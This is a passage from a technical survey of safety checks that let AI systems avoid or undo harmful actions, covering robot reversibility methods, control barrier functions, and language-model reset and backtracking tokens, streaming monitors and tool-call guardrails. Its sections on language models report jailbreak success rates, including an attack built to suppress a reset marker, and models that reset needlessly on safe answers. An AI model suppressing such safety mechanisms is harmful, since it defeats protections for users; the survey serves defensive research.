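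An agent can use the scores as a penalty during training, or it can use them for resampling, where a checker rejects actions until the policy draws one that is reversible enough. In a version of a pole-balancing game limited to 50,000 steps, the checker let a policy that moved at random keep the pole up almost indefinitely. The recordings that trained the checker lasted only 20 steps on average. In another game, an agent with the checker learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on grass, which would have ruined the grass, though it learned more slowly. With the penalty, an agent solved all 1,000 levels in a set of Sokoban puzzles. In all of these games, the agent has only a handful of possible moves, so a few draws will usually include a good one.

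### Asking a person

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that uses a small number of human labels. It is meant for robots that learn by trial and error with nobody watching. Such a robot may push an object off the table and then keep practising for hours with nothing to pick up.

Xie and colleagues call a state irreversible if the robot can't get from it back to where it normally starts. Once the robot enters such a state, it stays in one until somebody helps. Every recording therefore consists of a reversible stretch, sometimes followed by an irreversible one, and a person can find the boundary by binary search. The person labels the middle state as reversible or irreversible, then repeats this on the half that contains the boundary. For a recording of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 labels.

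PAINT trains a classifier on the labels, and the robot requests a reset when the estimated probability that its state is reversible falls below 50%. PAINT also gives every irreversible state a lower reward than any in the task itself, so the policy learns to avoid these states.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks and averaged the results over five runs. PAINT needed 80 resets and about 1,000 labels to learn to move a mug, and 124 resets and about 2,100 labels to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps. The precedence penalty, combined with a similar rule for requesting help, needed significantly more resets on both tasks. For a simulated runner that could flip onto its back, PAINT needed about 750 resets and 8,700 labels, whereas a method that labels every step used three million.

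PAINT's classifier does not reliably identify what the robot can undo. In the fourth task, a maze with trenches, it marked almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places from which the agent could easily return. This sped up learning because the agent didn't need to go to those places, but a robot that used the classifier as a safety monitor would keep asking for help it didn't need.

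PAINT also lets an agent move at random for a while after it has detected an irreversible state, to collect more examples of such states. This clearly improved learning in the maze, but a physical robot that had just broken a glass should not move at random. Xie and colleagues did not test PAINT on a physical robot and leave that to future work.

### Undo in a grid world

PAINT leaves the undoing to a person. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, give the agent an undo operation of its own. They start from Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and corrects the table after every step. To this they add a reversibility estimate Φ. After each action, the program waits up to K steps to see whether the agent returns to the earlier state. It records y = 1 if so and y = 0 if not, and updates the estimate with a small learning rate α:

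Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

Actions with a low Φ receive a penalty. Separately, a rollback operator compares the result of each step with the table. If the outcome is at least three times as bad as expected, the program puts the agent back where it was.

Sorstkins and colleagues tested this on two small games, with 100,000 episodes for each version of the agent. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid beside a cliff. The full method cut falls from 2.2 per episode to 0.004 and improved the average score from −400 to −180. In Taxi, a cab on a 5-by-5 grid carries a passenger and loses 10 points for each illegal pickup or drop-off. Illegal actions fell from 110 per episode to 0.07, while the share of episodes with a successful delivery fell from 99.4% to 98.5%.

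They then removed the parts one at a time. With rollback alone, the agent scored −175 in CliffWalking, slightly better than with the full method. With the reversibility penalty alone, it fell 2.4 times per episode, more often than ordinary Q-learning. The improvement therefore came entirely from rollback, and adding the reversibility penalty slightly lowered the score.

The number of rollbacks suggests how this happened. In Taxi, the agent used about 112 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions that the ordinary agent committed. It apparently kept making the same mistakes, and the program undid each one after checking the result. A robot that worked this way would have to break the glass before the program could detect the mistake.

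The operator is available only because the environments are small simulations, where the program can keep the old state. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the previous state can be restored, which may be hard to do in a real system.

### Checking before the irreversible step

Knowing which actions are irreversible is useful even without an undo operation, because a robot can save its most careful checks for them. Huang and colleagues let their rover take reversible actions based on the planner's assumptions, since a wrong assumption then wastes only time. Before an irreversible action, the rover must verify every condition the action depends on.

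In one rover mission, a power unit has failed and the only working replacement modules are in live units. Removing one requires approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes. While it waits, the rover removes the broken module from the failed unit, a step it could easily undo. In one run Earth refused the request, and a rover that always acted on assumptions would have removed the live module before the refusal arrived.

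With this rule, the rover took no hazardous action in 21,000 randomised trials with accurate observations, whereas acting on assumptions throughout led to a hazardous action in 7% of trials. The rule's median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that verifies the conditions of every action.

The guarantee requires accurate measurements and a correct list of irreversible actions. The rover's list has two entries, removing a live module and handing over cargo. A kitchen robot's list would be much longer, and its entries would depend on the situation. For example, setting down a glass is easy to undo in the middle of a table but may not be easy to undo at the edge.

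### Keeping a fallback within reach

Control theory offers an approach that requires no undoing. The robot never leaves the set of states from which a safe fallback still works.

The basic concept is a control-invariant set. From every state in such a set, the robot has at least one action that keeps it inside. If the set contains no collisions or other failures, a robot that starts in it can stay safe indefinitely.

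A wheeled robot that can't steer and is driving straight towards a wall at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, where b is its braking deceleration. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this is 1 metre. The safe set is all states in which the distance d to the wall is at least v²/(2b), and braking keeps the robot inside it.

Now suppose the robot is still moving at 2 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres from the wall. It has touched nothing, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. A checker that tests only for contact would accept this state, even though stopping, resampling and rollback can no longer prevent the collision.

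Delays shrink the safe set. If the robot needs 320 milliseconds to react, as with the slow policy in the earlier glass example, it travels another 0.64 metres before it starts to brake. Gentler braking also shrinks the safe set. A robot carrying a full glass might have to brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared to avoid a spill, and then it needs 4 metres to stop.

Shielding applies this test to each proposed action. Suppose the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and its policy proposes to hold that speed for another tenth of a second. This would leave 1.1 metres, enough to stop, so the shield allows it. The policy then proposes the same action again, which would leave only 0.9 metres, too little to stop. The shield rejects the action and brakes immediately, and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

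A shield of this kind does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. It is a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. Here h = d − v²/(2b), the distance the robot has to spare. The rule is that h may shrink only in proportion to its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the robot's acceleration is u, then h changes at a rate of −v − vu/b, so the rule allows any acceleration up to:

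u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α set to 2 per second, a robot that is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second may still accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. If it is 1.2 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second, it must brake at 1.6 metres per second squared or more. When h reaches zero, it must brake fully. If the policy proposes an acceleration above the limit, the controller lowers it to the limit, which is a form of filtering.

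These methods never require the robot to return to an earlier state. It can pour a drink and hand it over, neither of which it can undo, and stay in the safe set throughout. Finding that set is the hard part. One formula is enough for braking in a straight line, but an arm holding a full glass has many joints, the water moves, and nobody has a simple formula for when it will spill.

### Refusing and recovering

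A fallback also has to be safe in the situation where the robot uses it. Stopping is the usual choice, but a robot that stops while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire, and some driverless vehicles have caused harm by stopping or pulling over. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about language models' safety checkers, which usually respond to danger by refusing to act. If the model is steering a car towards an obstacle, that refusal can cause the crash.

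Their alternative is to learn a monitor and a fallback policy together. Both depend on a value V, the closest that the system will ever come to failure if it does its best to stay away:

V(s) = max over π of the smallest ℓ(sₜ) at any later time t

Here ℓ measures the distance to failure in each state, and a negative V means failure is unavoidable. For the robot and the wall, V is the spare distance d − v²/(2b). The monitor allows an action if V is still positive afterward. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, by trial and error in a simulator to estimate these values from written descriptions of the scene, and they call the result ReGuard.

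In the main experiment, a simulated car moves at constant speed and a language model can only steer it. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached its goal safely in 77% of attempts and failed in 19%. A version with direct access to the simulator's true state, which shows roughly the best achievable result, succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%. GPT-5, without special training and with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 40% and failed in 59%, though much stronger models have appeared since.

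ReGuard was also used as a shield around three other language models and compared with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action. A real car would still be moving after a refusal. Unlike ReGuard, LlamaGuard also did not help the cars reach their goal more often.

Giving LlamaGuard a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because its monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. In the braking example, with steps of a tenth of a second, such a monitor would react about 0.2 metres from the wall. The robot needs a metre to stop, so even a good recovery policy would take over too late to prevent the crash.

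Two further experiments gave smaller or less direct evidence. In the first, a shopping agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model with no special training. In the second, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. As a shield, it raised safe arrivals from 45% to 64% for an ordinary driver, and from 26% to 42% for one who followed only advice that sounded urgent. ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre in advance, so this experiment tested only whether it could persuade the driver to make it.

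The main objection to this approach is that a learned safe set is limited by the model and data used to learn it, and the driving results support this objection. ReGuard's judgments of whether an ideal driver could still avoid a crash matched those of the version with access to the true state almost perfectly. But its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions that would have led to a crash under ReGuard's own fallback policy. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates how well its fallback can recover. In the terms used for resampling, the miss rate m is 0.44, and a checker with that miss rate reduces the odds of an unsafe action by a factor of only about 2.3.

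Hand-built safe sets also depend on a model. If the floor is wet and the wheeled robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1, and the set that looked safe includes states from which a collision is inevitable. An engineer can see from the formula that stopping distance depends on the braking deceleration b, measure b on a wet floor and add a margin, whereas a neural network has no single number to correct.

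Pandya and colleagues note that their training needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong. This is a matter of geometry for a car among obstacles, but for a robot handling a glass of water, the simulator would have to predict when wet glass slips from a gripper, how far the glass can tilt before it spills, and what kind of knock will crack it.

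## Experiments on language models that discard unsafe text

Researchers can test rollback in text without simulating physical details such as wet glass. Their experiments measure what rollback can achieve when undoing an output takes only computation.

### Training a model to start again

A marker proposed for language models in 2023 deletes the single token before it. Zhang and colleagues instead use a reset marker that discards the whole answer so far. They assume at most one reset per answer, so models can be trained to use the marker with standard methods.

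Safety datasets often contain a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. Ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, uses only the safe one, but Zhang and colleagues used both. They cut the unsafe answer off at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the remaining text. Each training example consists of the prompt, this unsafe beginning, the reset marker and the safe answer.

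Training reduces a loss that has two parts. Reducing the first makes the model more likely to write the marker and the safe answer after an unsafe beginning. Reducing the second makes it more likely to write the safe answer straight after the prompt. Neither part rewards the model for writing the unsafe beginning, so these examples don't teach it to produce such beginnings.

Preference tuning then trains the model to favour the better of two answers. In some pairs, the better answer starts unsafely, resets and ends safely, while the worse one is unsafe throughout. In others, the better answer is safe without a reset, while the worse one starts safely, resets and becomes unsafe.

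After supervised training alone, Llama-3-8B reset 0.2% of the time on prompts designed to test safety, and Gemma-2-2B reset 2.4% of the time. After preference tuning, the rates were 49.9% and 60.6%. This is probably because supervised training presents the reset marker only after unsafe text from the dataset and never penalises continuing, whereas preference tuning compares resetting with continuing directly. Supervised training did have some effect on Llama, which reset 66.7% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, but it rarely reset after its own words.

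The tuned models also reset too often. Llama reset on half of the prompts, although the same model trained without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models sometimes reset after a safe beginning, and none of their training pairs discourages replacing one safe answer with another. An unnecessary reset delays a text answer by about a second, but it would require a robot to make a needless movement.

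### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues tested both models on 1,033 prompts from four collections, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The models are now well behind the best available, so the comparison matters more than the absolute rates:

| Unsafe answers | Llama, no resets | Llama, resets | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picking the most probable token | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
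| One random draw | 14.4% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| At least one unsafe answer in ten draws | 66% | 16% | Over 80% | 39% |

With resets, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5% to 8% on one of the four collections. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Llama Guard 2 also selected the training examples, so any kind of harm it can't detect would be missing from both the training and the results.

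Resampling is an alternative to resets, but it was less effective. When the models without resets answered each prompt twice and the system kept the safer answer, the results were still less safe than a single answer from the models with resets. If unsafe answers were independent, two answers from the ordinary Llama would both be unsafe only 2.1% of the time (0.144²), which is lower than the 2.8% for a single answer from Llama with resets. The measured rate was higher, so the unsafe answers must cluster on certain prompts, where a second answer is likely to be unsafe too.

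On prompts that provoke resets, the resets lowered the system's useful output by about 12% and added a second of waiting. The loss of output on ordinary requests was negligible. An operator can make the marker less probable. A small reduction removed most of the delay with similar safety, but a large one doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

The success rates of four deliberate attacks fell from 62.5–85.0% to 2.6–37.0% against Llama, and from 50.4–82.0% to 11.6–60.0% against Gemma. One of the four, designed to suppress the reset marker, still succeeded 21.0% of the time against Llama and 27.5% against Gemma. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all their models remain far from adequately robust.

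### Replacing only the offending passage

A reset is wasteful when the fault is small, since it would discard pages of correct code because of one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage. The model emits a marker that identifies the broken rule, copies the passage word for word, emits another marker, writes a replacement and continues. Each rule has its own marker, so an operator can adjust the rules separately. For example, a medical researcher could switch off a rule against medical information.

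The test used 100 answers that begin helpfully and then turn toxic, and each model had to continue from the first toxic words. An ordinary Gemma 2 9B continued unsafely in 52% of cases, a version trained to reset in 45%, and the BSAFE version in 9%. The comparison somewhat favours BSAFE, because the test answers have the same form as its 128,000 training examples.

BSAFE barely changed the models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, and Sel and colleagues concluded that it does not reduce usefulness. Their later work contradicts this conclusion, because a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary model when a stronger model judged their chat answers. The training data contained generic, rather poor answers, and the mathematics problems, which each have a single correct solution, had not revealed the loss of quality.

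In the later *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) built the training data differently. They started with a good answer from the model itself and inserted a harmful passage at a plausible place. The original answer then supplied both the exact number of tokens to delete and the right way to continue. A model trained on this data won 49.4% of the chat comparisons.

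The correction is also shorter because the model now emits one marker for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. It no longer copies out the passage, which saves about 73 tokens per correction, or 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

The model then practises on its own output. A second language model, called the critic, looks for violations in each finished answer, and the model receives one of these rewards:

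| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer and deleted nothing | +1 |
| Deleted an unsafe passage and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted an unsafe passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted a safe passage | −0.5 |
| Wrote an unsafe passage and deleted nothing | −1 |

Ordinary models gave harmful answers to 24% to 28% of harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chats. Supervised training on the new data reduced this to between 14% and 17%, and practice with the critic reduced it to 1% or 2%. When the researchers planted harmful passages partway through an answer, the trained models failed 3% to 7% of the time with or without practice. Supervised training may have been enough here because the planted passages closely resemble its examples.

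Attacks succeeded 36.5% to 84.3% of the time against an ordinary model and 1.0% to 4.7% of the time after the full training. Scores on four academic tests changed by at most 0.3 points. Training each model took about 800 GPU hours.

### Prevention or repair

Sel and colleagues suggest that practice also teaches the model to avoid writing unsafe text. When they disabled the deletion markers in one model, its failure rate on the LMSYS requests rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. Avoidance therefore seems to account for about 6 of the 23 percentage points gained, and the rest depends on deleting text already written. Disabling the markers only in the middle of an answer gave a failure rate of 7%.

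This is partly because an answer that goes wrong and recovers receives the same +1 reward as one that never goes wrong, so training does little to favor prevention. That is sensible for text, as long as nobody has read the deleted part, but a robot trained with these rewards would receive as much for spilling water and mopping it up as for carrying the glass carefully.

Sel and colleagues also repeated the training with a weaker critic, which judged 82% of test cases correctly, compared with about 98% for the original. The failure rate on the LMSYS requests rose only to between 2% and 4%. A critic used in training can apparently make many mistakes without ruining the result, perhaps because the mistakes partly average out over many examples. They don't average out when a checker decides whether to release a particular output.

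### Keeping the deleted text in the model's context

Like the reset marker, Sel and colleagues' deletion markers remove the unsafe passage from the displayed text but leave it in the model's context. This is simple to run because the system doesn't have to rewind the model's internal state. It can also make the next attempt safer, because the model has learned to write something safe after an unsafe passage and a marker.

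Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested how much seeing the deleted passage helps a model. Their system holds back the newest 40 tokens of an answer while a second model checks the text. If the second model flags it, the system deletes those tokens, rewinds the generating model's internal state and tries again, up to five times. The generating model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave harmful answers to 12.3% of the test prompts without intervention. Plain resampling after each rollback reduced this only to 10.1%.

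They then gave the deleted text back to the model, asked it for a short self-criticism and began the new passage with that criticism. The harmful share fell to 4.5%. Quality also fell slightly, with the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's dropping from 58.3% to 56.0%.

But the model didn't need to see the deleted text for most of this gain. When Hu and colleagues had the model continue from a few words of apology instead, the harmful share fell to 6.1%. An apology in the middle of an answer probably steers almost any continuation towards a refusal. Seeing the deleted text accounts for at most the remaining 1.6 percentage points of the reduction.

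Context can also keep a model generating unsafe text. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses this in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes. A classifier checks the first block of text, and if it flags the block, the system blanks it out again along with part of the user's prompt. Removing some of the prompt weakens whatever was pushing the model towards unsafe text.

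Diffusion language models are a closer parallel to robot policies that refine a whole action chunk at once, but the gains with these models have been smaller. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) steers them selectively while they fill in the text. On one set of 600 prompts, selective steering reduced unsafe outputs from 38.6% to 29.4%, while steering throughout reduced them to 32.4%. Generating eight outputs and keeping the best was safer still, but took 256 passes through the model instead of 32.

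In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to recover from unsafe reasoning without deleting it. The models write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, a monitor finds the point where the reasoning turns unsafe, and the model practises reaching a safe answer from there. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fixed examples used in earlier backtracking methods differ too much from the mistakes a model makes itself.

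With this training, Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers on one set of adversarial prompts rose from 56.0% to 95.1%. Similar training without practice starting from unsafe reasoning reached 82.8%. The model still answered 96.4% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, slightly down from 98.8%. Recovery was much harder when the reasoning had become unsafe gradually. Two other models trained this way reached a safe answer in only 23.5% and 37% of such cases, though they never did without the training.

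This is closer to what a robot has to do after executing an action, because the model must continue from the bad state. The model has an advantage over the robot, since unsafe reasoning does no damage by itself if nobody sees it or acts on it.

### Text that has already reached the reader

Every method that discards text works only if the text has not yet reached a reader or triggered a tool. Chatbots often stream their output, showing each word as soon as the model produces it, so a user may have already read a dangerous instruction by the time it is deleted.

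A reset can come at any point in an answer, so a server that streams immediately may show text that the model later discards. To prevent this, the server would have to hold back the whole answer until it is finished. The extra second that Zhang and colleagues measured is the added delay before the first word that survives, and doesn't include this wait. If the model instead deletes a stated number of tokens, the server can use a shorter buffer, but it must be at least as long as the deletion. If the model deletes 60 tokens and the server has held back only 40, the user has already seen the first 20 of them.

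Hu and colleagues measured the tradeoff between safety and speed by counting the average number of tokens a user waits for, including during corrections. With a 40-token buffer and self-criticism, the average was 57 tokens. That is a wait of about two to three seconds at 21 to 29 tokens a second, the approximate speeds implied by Sel and colleagues' estimate.

They then compared two ways of using more time. Allowing more retries with a short buffer stopped helping when about 4.5% of answers were still harmful. Lengthening the buffer to 120 tokens, a wait of four to six seconds, reduced the harmful share to about 1%, though answer quality gradually declined. A longer buffer lets the checker read more before any text is released and lets the system return to a point before the answer became unsafe. If the system goes back only a little way, most continuations may still be unsafe, in which case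 more retries help little, as in the rejection-sampling example of the wedged gripper.

Microsoft by default buffers generated text and checks it before release. To reduce delays, it also introduced a filter that runs alongside the stream, but recommends it only to developers whose software can remove text already shown to the user. On Anthropic's platform, a classifier can stop an answer after part of it has been sent. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* says to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, because otherwise the refusals continue. It also warns that resending the same request to the same model usually produces another refusal, and advises trying a different model.

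Faster detection would allow a shorter buffer, but partial answers are hard to judge. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) notes that ordinary moderation models work better on more complete answers, so they tend to stop harmful ones late. It trains a monitor on 29,000 prompts and answers with labels for individual tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a monitor to forecast harm. During training, software samples many continuations of a partial answer and scores how harmful they are, so the monitor can learn to flag an answer that is still harmless but likely to become harmful. A version with one billion parameters missed 3.5% of harmful outputs in a streaming test.

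Even a perfect monitor can affect only later output. In *SafeRI* (2026), a system for models that take both images and text, a warning at one token turns on a correction from the next step onwards. The paper calls this "causal but not retroactive".

### Tool calls

Language models increasingly act through tools, which are programs that can search a database, send an email or cancel an order. A tool call is still text while the model is writing it, so it can be corrected before the tool runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks each call against rules as the model writes it. If an argument breaks a rule, the system deletes back to the last acceptable part and continues from there, which takes much less computation than rewriting the whole call.

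Deleting a tool call after the tool has run removes only the record of the call. If the call cancelled an order, the order stays cancelled, and a model whose context no longer contains the call might try to cancel it again. This is the output commit problem from distributed computing, with a language model as the sender.

A safety check can finish too late even when it examines only the user's request. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, such checks run at the same time as the model by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tools by the time a request fails the check. Developers can make the model wait for the check instead, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent is too costly or risky. They can also require human approval for particular tools. In OpenAI's example, when the agent decides to cancel a customer's order, the program pauses until a person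 agrees.

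## Experiments that check robot actions before they are executed

Software can check a robot's next movement before the motors receive it. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) describes the loop that most experiments use to do this. The policy samples several action chunks from the same observation, a checker scores each one, the system selects the highest-scoring chunk, and the robot executes it. The loop then repeats with a new observation.

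This is plain best-of-N, which can reject every chunk only if the system also sets a minimum score. *TapSampling* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards chunks below such a minimum, then has the robot execute a weighted average of the rest. Averaging smooths out random differences, but an average of safe chunks may be unsafe. For example, if one chunk passes to the left of a glass and another to the right, their average can hit the glass.

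### Where the scores come from

Nobody has a formula for a good grasp, so developers usually train the checker on examples of good and bad actions.

V-GPS, a method from 2024, learns a value for each action from recorded attempts and then re-ranks the actions that a frozen policy proposes. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a simple way of learning such a score. In simulation, they let the frozen policy attempt each task 100 times and labelled every executed chunk with the outcome of the whole attempt. Their checker, HDH, learns to estimate:

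Q(x, U) = P(task succeeds | robot executes chunk U in situation x, then follows the frozen policy)

These labels take little work to collect, because somebody only has to record how each attempt ended, but they are crude. A failed attempt may contain many good chunks, and all of them get the label "failure". If a robot spills some water but still delivers the glass, the chunk that caused the spill gets the label "success".

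RoboMonkey (2025) uses a much larger checker, built on a model pretrained on images and text. It trains this checker on pairs of actions, using expert demonstrations to decide automatically which action in each pair is better.

Demonstrations contain few bad actions, so Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Back to Move Forward*, make their own. Some are expert chunks from the wrong moment of the same demonstration, such as opening the gripper when the robot should be lifting. Others come from the policy itself, run with fewer denoising passes than usual so that the movement is rough. Their checker, TeV, gives each chunk an energy E, where lower is better, and training reduces this loss:

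loss = max(0, margin + E(good) − E(bad))

The loss reaches zero once the bad chunk's energy exceeds the good chunk's by the margin. This trains the checker to identify the better of two chunks, but not to judge whether either is good enough to execute. A system that must be able to reject every chunk would have to find a reliable cut-off separately.

Zhao and colleagues create bad examples by reversing demonstrated motions. If a demonstration takes t steps, they assume that any k of those steps complete k/t of the task, and that reversing them undoes the same fraction. Their checker learns to predict this change in progress. It would probably score recovery motions incorrectly, because it has learned to give negative scores to motions like backing away from a glass.

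FOREWARN scores action chunks by their predicted outcomes. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, estimates the state each chunk would lead to, and a model pretrained on images and text evaluates these predictions. The checker can then consider consequences as well as motions, but the world model's errors can make the scores wrong. For example, a chunk may get a high score if the world model predicts that a glass will land upright when it would actually tip over.

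Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that varies the cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions. All used the same policy, which succeeded 73.2% of the time with a single sample. Picking one of four samples at random gave 74.3%, FOREWARN 75.0% and TeV 79.8%. V-GPS reduced success to 67.2%, so adding a checker can make a policy perform worse. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves, and the developers of those methods might have tuned them better.

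### How many candidates to sample

RoboMonkey reports that the error of the chosen action shrinks predictably as the number of samples grows. A simplified calculation suggests why. If there is one ideal action, the samples scatter around it in d independent directions, and the checker always picks the nearest one, then the expected distance from the ideal action falls roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples. Ten times as many samples would cut the error to a tenth in one dimension, but only to 72% of its original size in seven dimensions, a common size for a single arm command.

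Real checkers don't always pick the action closest to the expert's. Given four candidates, TeV picked one of the two closest in just over 70% of cases, compared with 50% for a random choice. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 62.0% with two candidates to 79.8% with four, stayed there with eight and fell to 77.5% with sixteen. TACO, a checker that favours actions resembling its training data, did worse with 50 candidates (71.5%) than with four (76.0%). More candidates also give an imperfect checker more chances to overrate a bad action.

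Sampling more candidates raised the success rate in *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026). On ten long simulated tasks, the π0 policy succeeded 83.5% of the time with one sample, 84.0% with the paper's checker and four samples, and 89.3% with the checker and 32 samples.

Park and colleagues start from the observation that many of a robot's choices hardly matter. While an arm crosses open space, its sampled chunks are nearly identical, but just before a grasp they diverge. For each recorded state, the researchers sample several chunks and measure how much the policy's internal representations of them vary. They rescale this variance within each attempt to get a score ũ, which is zero for an average state, and give the state a training weight of:

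w = exp(βũ)

The weighting makes the checker learn mostly from moments such as the approach to a grasp, when the choice of chunk is more likely to affect the outcome. The constant β controls how strongly the weights differ.

### Results on physical arms

Hsieh and colleagues and Park and colleagues both tested their checkers on a robot arm with versions of π0.5, a successor to π0. HDH chose between two candidates and DIVER among sixteen:

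| Task | Checker | Trials per method | Success with one sample | Success with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | HDH | 50 | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | HDH | 50 | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close it | HDH | 50 | 32% | 56% |
| Put a block in a bowl | DIVER | 24 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Put a cup on a plate | DIVER | 24 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
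| Stack two blocks | DIVER | 24 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Close a drawer | DIVER | 24 | 66.7% | 75.0% |

With HDH, successes rose from 67 to 101 out of 150. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the result for the cube and drawer alone could be. When the soft toy started far away, the original policy sometimes closed the gripper before reaching it, whereas the robot with HDH kept approaching.

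In simulation, HDH raised success by much less, from 78.8% to 82.3% over 600 attempts. Choosing randomly between the two candidates gave 77.5%. A random choice should on average perform the same as a single sample, so the 1.3-point drop from 78.8% is due to chance, and HDH's 3.5-point gain is not very large by comparison. The gain may be smaller in simulation partly because the policy had less room to improve there.

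In physical trials, DIVER succeeded 69 times out of 96, compared with 56 for the policy alone. This difference is close to the smallest that would be hard to attribute to chance. A version of the checker without the special weights succeeded 63 times, so these trials cannot show whether the weights helped. The evidence is better on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, where π0.5 succeeded 43.1% of the time alone, 50.6% with the unweighted checker and 54.7% with DIVER.

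Hsieh and colleagues train a separate checker for each task, while Park and colleagues train one checker for all the tasks in a benchmark.

### Half a second to decide

At 20 actions a second, a chunk of ten actions lasts half a second. To keep the robot moving without pauses, the system must process a new observation, sample the candidates and check them within that time.

Suppose a system processes the camera images once, which takes 46 milliseconds, as it does for π0. Generating each candidate action then takes 40 milliseconds, and checking it takes 1. If the system generates candidates one after another, ten take 456 milliseconds, which just fits in the available time. Twelve take 538 milliseconds, so the robot has to wait. Generating the candidates in parallel on a graphics card saves much of this time.

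A slow checker can use up all the available time by itself. Park and colleagues measured 743 milliseconds for RoboMeter, a checker built on a model of images and text, compared with one millisecond for DIVER. Hsieh and colleagues also tried general-purpose models as checkers. The median decision took 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, long enough for a robot to execute 148 actions, and 27.7 seconds with GPT-5. Neither model achieved a higher success rate than HDH, even though the simulation paused until they answered.

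HDH raised the median time per decision from 681 to 718 milliseconds. About 11 milliseconds of the increase came from sampling a second candidate, and the rest from scoring. These figures include the simulator's running time, so they don't show whether the system would meet a physical robot's deadline. The real arm executed eight actions from each chunk at 15 actions a second. The software requested the next chunk two actions before the end, so the chunk had to arrive within about 133 milliseconds to avoid a pause. Hsieh and colleagues say the checker ran smoothly on the robot, but leave a detailed measurement of the delays to future work.

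RoboMonkey saves time by sampling only a few actions from the policy, fitting a Gaussian distribution to them and drawing more candidates from that distribution. Zhao and colleagues object that this ignores how the parts of a movement depend on each other. They instead train a small network to generate variations on the policy's own action chunks, which is about five times as fast as sampling from the policy.

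Zhang and Shah speed up checking by having a large model draw the gripper's path only once, on the first camera image. The software then scores each candidate chunk of actions by how closely it follows that path, which takes less than a millisecond for five candidates. But the path stays fixed for the whole attempt, so if somebody moves the target object, chunks that lead to its old position will still score higher.

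Real-time chunking, a method by Black and colleagues, lets a robot keep moving while its policy computes the next sequence of actions, or chunk. Suppose the robot has executed five actions of a ten-action chunk when it requests a new one, and the computation takes 200 milliseconds, the time needed for four actions. The robot executes actions six to nine of the old chunk in the meantime. The policy freezes these as the first four actions of the new chunk and generates the rest to fit them, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture to match its surroundings. When the new chunk is ready, the robot continues from that chunk's fifth action.

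If a chunk has H actions, the system requests the next one after s actions, and the computation lasts d actions, the old chunk covers the wait only if:

s + d ≤ H

In the example, 5 + 4 is less than 10. A 743-millisecond check would take up about 15 actions, so no request time would work with a ten-action chunk.

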